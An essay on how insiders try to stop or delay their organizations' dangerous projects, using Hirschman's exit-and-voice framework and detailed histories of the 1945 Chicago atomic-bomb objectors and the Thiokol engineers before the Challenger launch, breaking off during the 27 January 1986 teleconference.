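# Scientists and Engineers Who Tried to Stop or Delay Their Own Organizations' Dangerous Projects

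## How people inside an organization can slow or stop its projects

Insider restraint is an attempt by people working on a project to stop, delay or limit it. They may be scientists, engineers, managers or junior staff, and they usually object to something they helped build. They tend to know more about its faults than outsiders do, but have less say over it than the directors, officials or generals above them. This section covers what they can do from that position and when it works.

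Six attempts are documented well enough to be useful. In 1945, scientists in Chicago tried to influence how the United States would use the atomic bomb. In 1986, engineers at the rocket contractor Thiokol argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger. Boeing employees had doubts about the 737 MAX airliner, Google staff campaigned against military AI work, and Frances Haugen took Facebook's internal research on Instagram outside the company. The sixth attempt has been under way since 2023 among staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

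### Voice, exit, refusal and disclosure

Most objections begin as voice, which means objecting while staying in the organization, by memo, meeting, petition or vote. Voice lets an engineer explain a problem in detail, including which part fails, at what load, and what test would settle the matter. But managers can hear the objection and continue the project anyway. By staying, the engineer also risks retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for objecting.

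Exit means leaving the organization in protest, or threatening to. When someone resigns, the project loses their work, at least until managers find a replacement. The person who resigns gives up a salary and, usually, any further influence over the project.

Someone can also keep the job but refuse a particular task, such as writing code, running a test or signing a certificate. How much this achieves depends mostly on whether a colleague will do the task instead. A programmer's refusal usually causes little delay if ten others could take on the assignment. Refusal has more effect when it comes from someone with sign-off authority, whose formal approval a project needs before it can proceed. European Union law, for instance, requires a "qualified person" to certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer releases it for sale. That person can hold back a batch by not certifying it,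 without having to persuade anyone else to act. Leaders may be able to get around this by appointing a more agreeable signatory, narrowing what the signature covers, or asking repeatedly until the person agrees, so it matters a good deal who chooses the signatory and who can overrule them.

Disclosure means giving information to the press, a regulator, a legislature or an outside evaluator. Its purpose is to involve people whom the organization's leaders do not control, and it depends on those people to have any effect. It may change nothing if the regulator lacks the power to halt the project or the newspaper's readers lose interest in a week. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, because an engineer who turns out to be wrong cannot withdraw documents that a newspaper has printed the way they could withdraw a memo.

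### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm, organization or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and complain (voice). Hirschman thought economists paid attention only to exit. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their view of a school by withdrawing their child. Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

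Hirschman distrusted exit alone because of the Nigerian railways, which gave him the idea for the book. They ran badly even though customers could switch to trucks, partly because the customers most likely to put pressure on the managers had switched. The state covered the losses, so the managers could do without those customers. Hirschman saw the same pattern in city schools, where the parents best placed to press for improvement are often the first to move their children.

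When engineers can easily leave a dangerous project, opposition inside it can weaken. If the five most worried engineers resign, fewer people are likely to object at the next safety review, and the project may run more smoothly than before. Rulers have used this effect deliberately. Hirschman gave the example of Castro's Cuba, which reduced opposition at home by letting critics emigrate or pushing them to. An employer that offers generous severance can do something similar without bad intent.

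The threat of exit, by contrast, strengthens a complaint. An organization is more likely to listen to someone it needs who could leave than to someone with nowhere to go. The worried engineers may therefore have the most influence while they are able to resign but have not yet done so. Loyalty, the third term in the title, makes members slower to leave when an organization begins to decline. As long as it is not blind, it also gives them a reason to speak up, because they still think of the organization as theirs.

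Hirschman was writing mostly about customers and members. A customer can escape a bad product by changing brands, but an engineer who leaves a weapons laboratory still faces the danger from the weapon. Hirschman noticed a milder version of this problem among families who moved to the suburbs but still had to live with the decay of the city they had left. Resignation therefore gives little protection to an insider who is worried about harm to the public. It is useful if it deprives the project of something it needs or makes other people pay attention.

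Hirschman later wrote that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* had biased its comparison against voice (speaking up), because he had treated exit (leaving) as generally having no drawbacks except where loyalty is present, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. Employees who resign can lose unvested shares or a work visa, and those who speak up can lose their jobs anyway.

The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974 that the scheme had a gap, because members make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, and can combine them freely. A person can resign and explain why in public, as in a protest resignation, or stay and keep quiet, as most worried employees probably do.

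In 1986 Guillermo O'Donnell refined the concept of voice by separating vertical voice, addressed to those in charge, from horizontal voice, the talk among equals that comes before it. Before two hundred people can sign a petition, they have to find out that they agree. They also face a free-rider problem, because each of them could benefit from a successful petition without taking the risk of signing it. Hirschman's answer was that people value taking part as well as the result. Signing is dangerous for the first ten people and much less so for the two-hundredth, so a petition can stall completely or grow very fast depending on what each person expects the others to do.

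Is voice worth anything without the threat to leave? The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder argued in 2017 that it is not. In their formal model, translated here from citizens and governments to staff and employers, an employer gives way only when two conditions hold:

- L > C, where L is what the employer loses if the objectors go and C is what it costs the employer to give way
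- E < V, where E is what leaving costs the objectors and V is what the concession is worth to them

The threat is empty if the employer can bear the loss or the objectors will not really leave. Otherwise, the objectors hardly need to say anything. The three political scientists gave the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled about 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Swedish governments, even Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could always move its money abroad.

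Suppose twenty engineers threaten to quit unless their company drops a product. Losing them would cost the company $5 million, dropping the product would cost $2 million, and all twenty could find other work within a month, so the company gives way. If they had made the same threat a month later, after the directors had signed a contract with a $30 million penalty for withdrawal, C, the cost of stopping, would have been $32 million and the engineers would have lost. The signing was a commitment point, the moment after which stopping a project costs its leaders much more than before. An announced launch date can have the same effect. Money already spent is not part of C, because stopping will not bring it back, though directors may feel it is a reason to go on.

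The model treats the dispute as a fight over a fixed sum, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. That describes a dispute over tax fairly well, but not a dispute over whether a rocket will explode, because the engineer and the director both want it not to. There a memo can work without a threat, by convincing the director that going ahead would be worse than stopping. A great deal of engineering review succeeds this way. The threat becomes important when the leaders understand the danger and still want to proceed, or when the danger falls on someone else.

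It also assumes that the objectors have already organized, and costly exit may be one reason they do. People who cannot leave have more reason to join together. Scott Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* describes a dilemma for leaders. If they suppress exit, they can concede less to individual members, but they make it more likely that the members will find a common voice. A company that ties staff down with unvested shares may end up keeping its critics. Staff may be worst off when leaving is easy enough to draw off the most worried people one at a time but too costly for a joint threat to quit to be believable. Gehlbach's model assumes that members all want the same thing and know everything relevant, which he accepted would make some readers uncomfortable. Staff on a secret project often want different things and lack relevant information.

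Exit and voice can also strengthen each other. Hirschman (1993) revisited his scheme after the fall of East Germany, where emigration and protest had acted as alternatives for most of forty years. In 1989 they combined, and the departures and the demonstrations in major cities together brought down the communist regime. A state is very different from an engineering department, but the case makes it hard to maintain that every resignation weakens the people who stay. When colleagues hear about a departure and the reasons for it, they may be persuaded that others share their doubts. This can be tested more directly in studies of tech workers and whistleblowers.

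### What counts as success

Objectors rarely get everything they ask for, and it helps to separate four outcomes.

- Stopped: the organization gives up the project.
- Delayed: the project goes ahead later than planned.
- Changed in its terms: the project goes ahead with limits, such as an extra test, a narrower set of uses or a clause in the contract.
- Only recorded: nothing about the project changes, but a memo, a set of minutes or a dissenting vote remains in the files.

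These are ordered by how much the objectors won, which does not always match how much good they did. A six-month delay in which engineers repair the fault can be worth more than a cancellation, but a delay in which nobody does anything only postpones the accident. An objection that managers ignored can still help an investigator or a court years later, or the next person who raises the same fault.

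The harder problem is to decide what the objection itself caused. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Consider an invented case:

Suppose engineers at firm A persuade its directors to drop an autonomous weapon due in March. Firm B then takes over the contract and delivers the same weapon in May.

This is a complete victory inside firm A, but for anyone the weapon might hit, it is a two-month delay. The engineers succeeded if they wanted no part in the weapon, but failed if they wanted to prevent it from being built.

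Usually nobody knows in advance whether another firm will take over a dropped project, so the effect of stopping it depends on probabilities. Suppose a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident if firm A builds it, and there is an 80 per cent chance that firm B will take the contract if A's engineers get A to drop it. If B is as careful as A, the engineers have cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. If B is less careful and its version has a 15 per cent chance of a serious accident, the risk becomes 0.8 × 15, or 12 per cent, slightly higher than if A had built it. If only A can build the weapon, stopping it removes the whole 10 per cent risk. The public dispute may also lead B's own engineers to question the project.

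The comparison can also mislead because leaders may drop a project for reasons unrelated to the objection. For example, the project may have been over budget, and a petition gave the directors a respectable excuse to cancel it. The best evidence of an objection's effect is usually what the plan was just before the objection arrived, and whether anything else changed at about the same time.

### Which cases come to light

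The way these disputes become public partly explains why engineers seem nearly always right and managers seem almost never to listen. After a disaster, investigators collect and publish the internal memos. When a manager agrees with a memo and shelves the project, there is no disaster to investigate, and the memo stays private. People also have little reason to remember an engineer who predicted a failure that never came.

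The public record can greatly distort how often leaders heed warnings and how often disaster follows when they don't. Suppose that staff object to 100 projects. Leaders quietly drop or repair 30 of them and go ahead with the other 70, of which 5 end in disaster. If investigators publish only the memos from those 5, every warning in the public record will have been correct and ignored. In fact, leaders heeded 30 of the 100 warnings, and disaster followed in 5 of the 70 cases where they did not, or about 7 per cent.

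The other 65 objections were not necessarily wrong. If an engineer says that a launch has a 1 in 20 chance of killing the crew, a safe landing doesn't refute her, because she expected one 19 times out of 20. Some of the 65 were false alarms and others were warnings about real dangers that happened not to cause harm, but outsiders can't tell them apart.

When no disaster follows, a dispute comes to light because staff made it public through an open letter, a walkout or a leak. Public campaigns are therefore easier to find than disputes settled in a short conversation in a director's office. Secrecy, which is common in weapons programmes and AI companies, hides still more cases. So a handful of famous cases can show how an objection moved through an organization and where it stalled, but they can't be used to estimate how often objections succeed.

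Hindsight affects even the well-documented cases. A warning looks unmistakable when an inquiry prints it on its own page, but the manager received it among hundreds of documents, some of them also warnings, and did not know which one would matter.

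## The Chicago scientists and the atomic bomb, 1945

The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret programme to build the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi supervised the construction of the first reactor there, Eugene Wigner led the design of the reactors that made plutonium, and Glenn Seaborg found a way to extract it. They had finished these jobs by early 1945, and *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) describes how some of the staff began to think about what nuclear weapons would mean after the war. Their colleagues at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was assembling the bomb, were still racing to finish. The lull gave the Chicago scientists time to object, but it also meant that refusing to work would probably not have delayed the first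 bombs.

### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

The most persistent objector was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to start work on a bomb. At first he wanted the army to use it. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the army took over, to speed up the work. He argued that the public would not grasp the power of atomic weapons, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used them in the war, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history.

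By March 1945 Szilard was more worried about what would come afterwards. He wrote a long memorandum arguing that the United States was so vulnerable to atomic attack that it had to seek international control. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction to President Roosevelt, who died on 12 April before Szilard could see him. President Truman's staff sent him instead to James Byrnes, a former senator and close adviser to Truman. They met at the end of May, and Byrnes flatly refused to pass the memorandum on, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard had come to warn of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Byrnes thought the bomb would be useful in post-war negotiations and might make Russia "more manageable".

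### The Interim Committee

Byrnes was also Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up that month. Accounts differ on whether the committee was meant to advise on the use of the bomb. The official wording that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes covers wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation, while Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists wartime use among its duties. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, and Met Lab director Arthur Compton.

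On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. According to Burr's document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), the historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The members also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists". On 1 June, after Byrnes spoke in favor of using the bomb, they recommended dropping it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Compton reported this in Chicago, a group of his staff formed their own committee to try to reverse the advice, which Stimson had already received.

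### The Franck Report

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, chaired the Met Lab committee, whose seven members included Szilard and Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, wrote most of its report, which the committee finished on 11 June. He later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for long. The basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge, it said, and the British and French could catch up quickly. Soviet scientists had understood the implications by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. The United States could not corner the uranium supply either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had large reserves.

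Other countries would therefore get the bomb, and the committee did not think that America's larger industry would protect the country. That industry could make more and better bombs, but a rival who expected to lose a long race would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in the big cities and setting them all off together. The United States was especially exposed because so many of its people and factories were in a few metropolitan areas. The scientists saw only two defences, an international agreement or the dispersal of cities and industry across the country, and they knew dispersal would be hard.

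Franck and colleagues argued that an agreement required trust, so it mattered a great deal how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States prepared the weapon in secret and dropped it without warning, other nations would hardly believe its proposal to abolish such weapons. The scientists also doubted that Americans would approve of such an attack. The country had large stocks of poison gas, yet polls showed that the public opposed using it even to shorten the war with Japan.

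The committee therefore proposed a demonstration "on the desert or a barren island", in front of representatives of the nations allied against Germany and Japan. The United States could then say that it had not used the weapon and offer to give it up under international supervision. The committee did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

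The committee also considered what to do if international control was hopeless. In that case it saw even less reason to use the bomb early, because doing so would start the arms race immediately. It would be better to keep quiet, let rivals guess whether the bomb worked, and spend five or six years building a substantial stockpile. The case against early use therefore did not depend on Stalin accepting controls. But the committee admitted that the same reasoning counted against the demonstration, which would also have started the race. It also admitted that waiting could backfire if the secret leaked or if the public would not support further work on a weapon it had never seen.

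The Chicago scientists were nearly right that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They were much less accurate about the bomb's power. They expected a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, and thought the first bombs might be too weak to break Japan's will to resist. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki about eight weeks later had roughly the force they expected in 1955. They probably made this error because Los Alamos designed the bombs, and under the rule of compartmentalization each worker was supposed to know only what his or her own task required.

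Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the "probable net saving of many lives". He added that unless the bomb was used in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Rabinowitch later remembered the feeling of living behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

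### The Scientific Panel's reply

According to von Hippel and Yoshida, Stimson responded by asking the Scientific Panel for its view. Compton, who ran the laboratory where the objectors worked and had forwarded their report with a critical note, was one of the four physicists on the panel that judged it. Oppenheimer signed the panel's reply on 16 June.

Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later talks. Others wanted immediate military use, which they thought would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. The Panel was closer to the second group and wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the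 war". It also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and asking how to cooperate over it. The members added that, as scientists, they had "no claim to special competence" in political, social or military problems.

Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the Panel had changed the purpose of the demonstration. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to allied governments to prepare for arms control. The Panel judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender, but the Chicago scientists had not claimed that it would.

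Even as an answer to that different question, the reply was only partly convincing. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which would have done no damage on land if the bomb had gone off over the centre. The light would have peaked after about 1.5 seconds and fallen to a tenth of its peak by about 8 seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and it would have left nothing to inspect. A bomb over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area 3 kilometres wide. They write that this would "possibly" have done as much to end the war as destroying two cities 700 and 950 kilometres away. Like many historians, they think the Soviet attack on Manchuria on 8 August affected Japan's leaders more than the bombs did.

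On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel and confirmed its own earlier recommendation, but it did not fully accept the Panel's advice to consult four allied governments. Instead, Truman was to mention at his coming meeting with Stalin and Churchill that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, according to Atomic Archive.

### The July petition

Szilard then turned from strategic to moral arguments. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". It compared the American bombing of Japanese cities to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years before, and asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

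Szilard explained the change in a letter of 4 July to colleagues at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and at Los Alamos. He left out arguments from expediency because they pointed both ways and needed a long analysis of the post-war world (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*). He admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he still wanted scientists on record as opposing the bombing on moral grounds. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested risked their lives and the Chicago scientists risked only "the displeasure" of the people in charge.

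To win more support, Szilard softened the text. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. In it, Szilard asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan did refuse, Truman should decide for himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard did not ask for a demonstration. He removed the lines about ruthless annihilation and the raids on England and argued instead that America's lead in atomic power brought an "obligation of restraint", which is nearer to the Franck Report's concern with trust.

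Szilard and 69 others signed the petition. They included Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory, but also many junior chemists, research assistants and technicians. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor in the biology division, signed.

### The Daniels poll

Compton also had the chemist Farrington Daniels, who by then directed the Met Lab, poll the scientists. Daniels (1945) gave the count in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Section chiefs showed the questions to their groups, and each member put the number of their choice in an envelope. About 150 of some 250 scientists answered. Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely and would fit the account by Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes on the history of science, which places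 the poll before the test explosion.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
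| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Each side could find support in these results. Options 1, 2 and 3, which all allowed eventual full use against Japan, received 87 per cent in total. Options 2, 3 and 4, which all began with some kind of demonstration, received 83 per cent.

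The poll is hard to interpret mainly because of option 2. A "military demonstration" might mean an explosion over an empty area of Japan or an attack on a military base. If the 69 scientists who chose it meant an empty area, only 15 per cent wanted to attack without a demonstration first. If they meant a base, 61 per cent accepted an attack on Japan as the first step. A defender of the bombings could even describe Hiroshima as option 2, since Truman called on Japan to surrender between the first bomb and the second. Daniels's ballots had no room for voters to explain what they meant.

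The wording of the question also biased the answers. *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, from Foreign Policy in Focus, reproduces the question, which was how any new weapons "should be used in the Japanese war". Only option 1 mentioned the lives of American troops, and neither the question nor the options mentioned Japanese lives. The poll is reasonable evidence that most of the scientists wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the weapons, but not that most of them agreed with Franck or with Szilard.

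### What happened to the petition

Wigner brought the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread well and a separate version collected 67 signatures. Military authorities then stopped its circulation, arguing that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Many workers could not have signed anyway, because they did not know what they were making.

At Los Alamos, Edward Teller, another Hungarian-born physicist, meant to collect signatures for the petition but asked Oppenheimer first. Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind and knew too little about it. Teller later said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention". A few weeks before, Oppenheimer had signed the Panel's advice to use the bomb, even though it disclaimed any special competence in politics. He apparently accepted that scientists could advise on the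 bomb when Stimson asked them to, but not when they organized themselves. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had decided long before.

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard agreed and gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

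Szilard was also wrong about the risks. On 4 July, the day Szilard wrote his reassuring letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's science adviser, seeking evidence against him. Gene Dannen, who maintains an online archive on Szilard, published Groves's letter as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. Groves hoped to learn that Szilard had revealed classified information to the British, which could have exposed Szilard to prosecution under the Espionage Act, but he failed.

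Less famous signers had less protection. Project officials later drew up two lists of them, sorted into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Dannen concludes that the lists were used to retaliate against signers, which the documents make plausible but do not prove. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance and others refused on principle, so it is hard to say how many lost jobs they wanted.

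### Was there a decision to influence?

Szilard told Truman that the "fateful decision" was in his hands. The popular story of that decision comes largely from Stimson's 1947 *Harper's* article, which he published after criticism of the bombings had troubled him. In that version, officials weighed the consequences of invading Japan against those of using the bomb, and chose the bomb.

Historians disagree about how much of a decision Truman made about using the bomb. Groves had told him on 25 April that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August and that Japan had always been the expected target. As Burr summarizes the debate, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman made a real decision between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not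 to override previous plans".

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, goes further in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025). According to a 2025 summary by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, he argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and that the one major decision Truman did make was a different one, which he did not fully understand. In earlier work, Wellerstein identified that decision as the choice to spare Kyoto, which Truman seems to have taken as a choice to hit a military target instead of civilians.

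If Wellerstein, Bernstein or Norris is right, the commitment to bomb Japan came well before anyone in Chicago objected, and nobody was waiting for advice on whether to do it. Truman could still have stopped the attack, but he would have had to cancel plans already under way, and a petition would first have had to convince him that there was a decision to make. If Alperovitz and Sherwin are right, Groves's delay matters more, because it may have kept a relevant argument from a president who was still deciding.

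A simpler reason to doubt that the petition would have changed much is that Truman, who never read it, could have said that he had met its first request. The Allies published surrender terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. Szilard could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, because the declaration left out the emperor's future and did not mention an atomic bomb.

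### After the war

In the terms of the previous section, the Franck Report and the petition were only recorded in 1945. They may have had more effect after the war, through the people who wrote and signed them. In September 1945 scientists from the Met Lab founded what became the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with the Franck committee as its core. John Simpson, who had signed the petition, was its first chairman, and Rabinowitch edited it until his death in 1973. That October they argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The scientists still could not speak freely, because the Manhattan District, the army office that ran the project, wrote to Szilard that Japan's surrender had not changed the limits on what staff could release.

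The scientists' main campaign was over who would control atomic energy in the United States. They opposed the May-Johnson bill, which they thought would leave it under military control, and supported Senator Brien McMahon's bill for a civilian commission. As part of that campaign, Rabinowitch asked the army in January 1946 to declassify the Franck Report, according to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012). The officer who forwarded the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had recognized the political problems before the bombs fell. The censors required eight changes, several with no technical justification. One line they removed expressed a fear that other nations would see America as something like "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein was not certain of the word "nascent".

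The *Bulletin* printed the censored text in May 1946, and Truman signed the McMahon bill into law that August. The report probably made little difference to the vote, because the scientists had been campaigning for months before anyone outside the project could read it. The organizing of June and July 1945 probably mattered more. In Chicago and at Oak Ridge, people who had worked in secrecy found out that colleagues shared their doubts, and some of them later led the campaign. But many scientists joined only after Hiroshima, and they might well have organized without the report or Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History suggests that the petition arguably added to the military distrust behind later investigations of scientists.

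Civilian control also fell far short of what the Franck committee had wanted. The new Atomic Energy Commission went on building bombs, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb although the commission's scientific advisers had opposed it in 1949. The Franck committee had aimed mainly for international control, but the United Nations talks on it failed. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration of the bomb would have saved the talks, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that leaving the bomb unused would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did.

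## Thiokol's engineers and the Challenger launch, 1986

The engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, were better placed to stop a project than the Chicago scientists had been. They knew the boosters' fault in detail, and officials at NASA, the US space agency, would not launch against the company's advice. For part of the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers' objection put the next day's launch on hold. Then Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

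Most of the evidence comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The commission took sworn testimony from the main participants on both sides.

### The joint, the O-rings and the cold

Thiokol made each booster's motor in four steel segments, which crews stacked at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. This left three "field joints" in each booster. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, 0.28 inches thick, circled the booster and sealed the narrow gap between the tang and the clevis. Putty shielded the rings from the burning gas inside.

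At ignition, gas pushed on the putty, which squeezed the air behind it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap and sealed the joint. This had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the same pressure bent the steel and widened the gap. The Rogers Commission calculated that the gap at the first ring widened by about 0.029 inches in the joint that failed. A warm ring springs back and stays against the metal as it moves, but a cold ring stays flattened, and gas can blow past before it seals. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

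Whether the rings sealed in the cold depended partly on the gap between the metal surfaces. In tests after the accident, the rings mostly sealed even at 25°F when the surfaces started 0.020 inches apart. When the surfaces started only 0.004 inches apart, the rings did not reliably hold back all the gas below 55°F. A narrow gap can squeeze a ring so tightly that it fills its groove, leaving no room for the gas to get behind it and push it into place.

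The second O-ring was supposed to be the backup, but it too could lose contact once the joint had bent. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, saw this long before Thiokol accepted it. One of them, Leon Ray, objected to the design and warned of "catastrophic failure" in memos written in 1978 and 1979 and signed by his superior, John Miller. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the second memo, and Thiokol apparently received neither. In December 1982, Marshall's managers reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

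### The warnings of 1985

On 24 January 1985 NASA launched flight 51-C after a record cold spell in Florida, with the seals at about 53°F. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he found that hot gas had passed the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly recalled in *Pre-Disaster Background* that he told review boards at Marshall the cold was responsible, and that NASA managers insisted he soften the point for the higher boards. The final chart still stated that low temperature "enhanced probability of blowby" (gas getting past a ring), but also that the condition was acceptable.

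In March Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor's case, arranged a test of how quickly the rings recovered their shape. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates, then pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart, a little more slowly than the joint opened in flight. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place, so it did not prove that a joint would leak at 50°F. But in flight the danger was over within about 0.6 seconds, and the cold ring could not follow the metal by itself in that time. According to Boisjoly, Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release. NASA did not see them until July.

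In June Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight in April and found that the first ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, and the maximum in the company's model was 0.090. The second ring had held, but Boisjoly thought it might fail in a field joint, where it was less secure. On 31 July he sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (Boisjoly, 1985) called the outcome "a jump ball" if the same thing happened in a field joint, said that failure would result in "loss of human life", and asked for a full-time team to solve the problem. The memo did not mention temperature, and his boss stamped it COMPANY PRIVATE.

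Thiokol officially formed the team in August but gave it few people. In October Boisjoly reported that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed an order, and that his laboratory had been waiting since mid-September for a signal generator. The team asked for its own manufacturing, quality and safety engineers and several technicians. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster programme, told the members to "nurse" each task through the other departments instead.

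NASA headquarters heard about the erosion at a briefing on 19 August 1985. The briefing's conclusions were that the lack of a good second seal in the field joint was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying if crews leak-tested the joints properly. They did not mention cold. That October, Marshall sent Boisjoly to a conference to ask other engineers for help, but told him to talk about improving the joints and to leave out how urgent the problem was.

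### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA had called off a launch that day because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning. The forecast of 18°F overnight and about 26°F at launch alarmed engineers in Utah, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald asked him for a recommendation on temperature and said it should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

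In a first call at 5.45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol said NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. The main call, between Utah, Marshall and Kennedy, began at 8.45. The engineers had hurriedly prepared 14 charts, some by hand. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he could not. He knew only that the forecast temperature was "away from goodness", outside the range of earlier flights. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was blacker and covered much more of the joint. Lund then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

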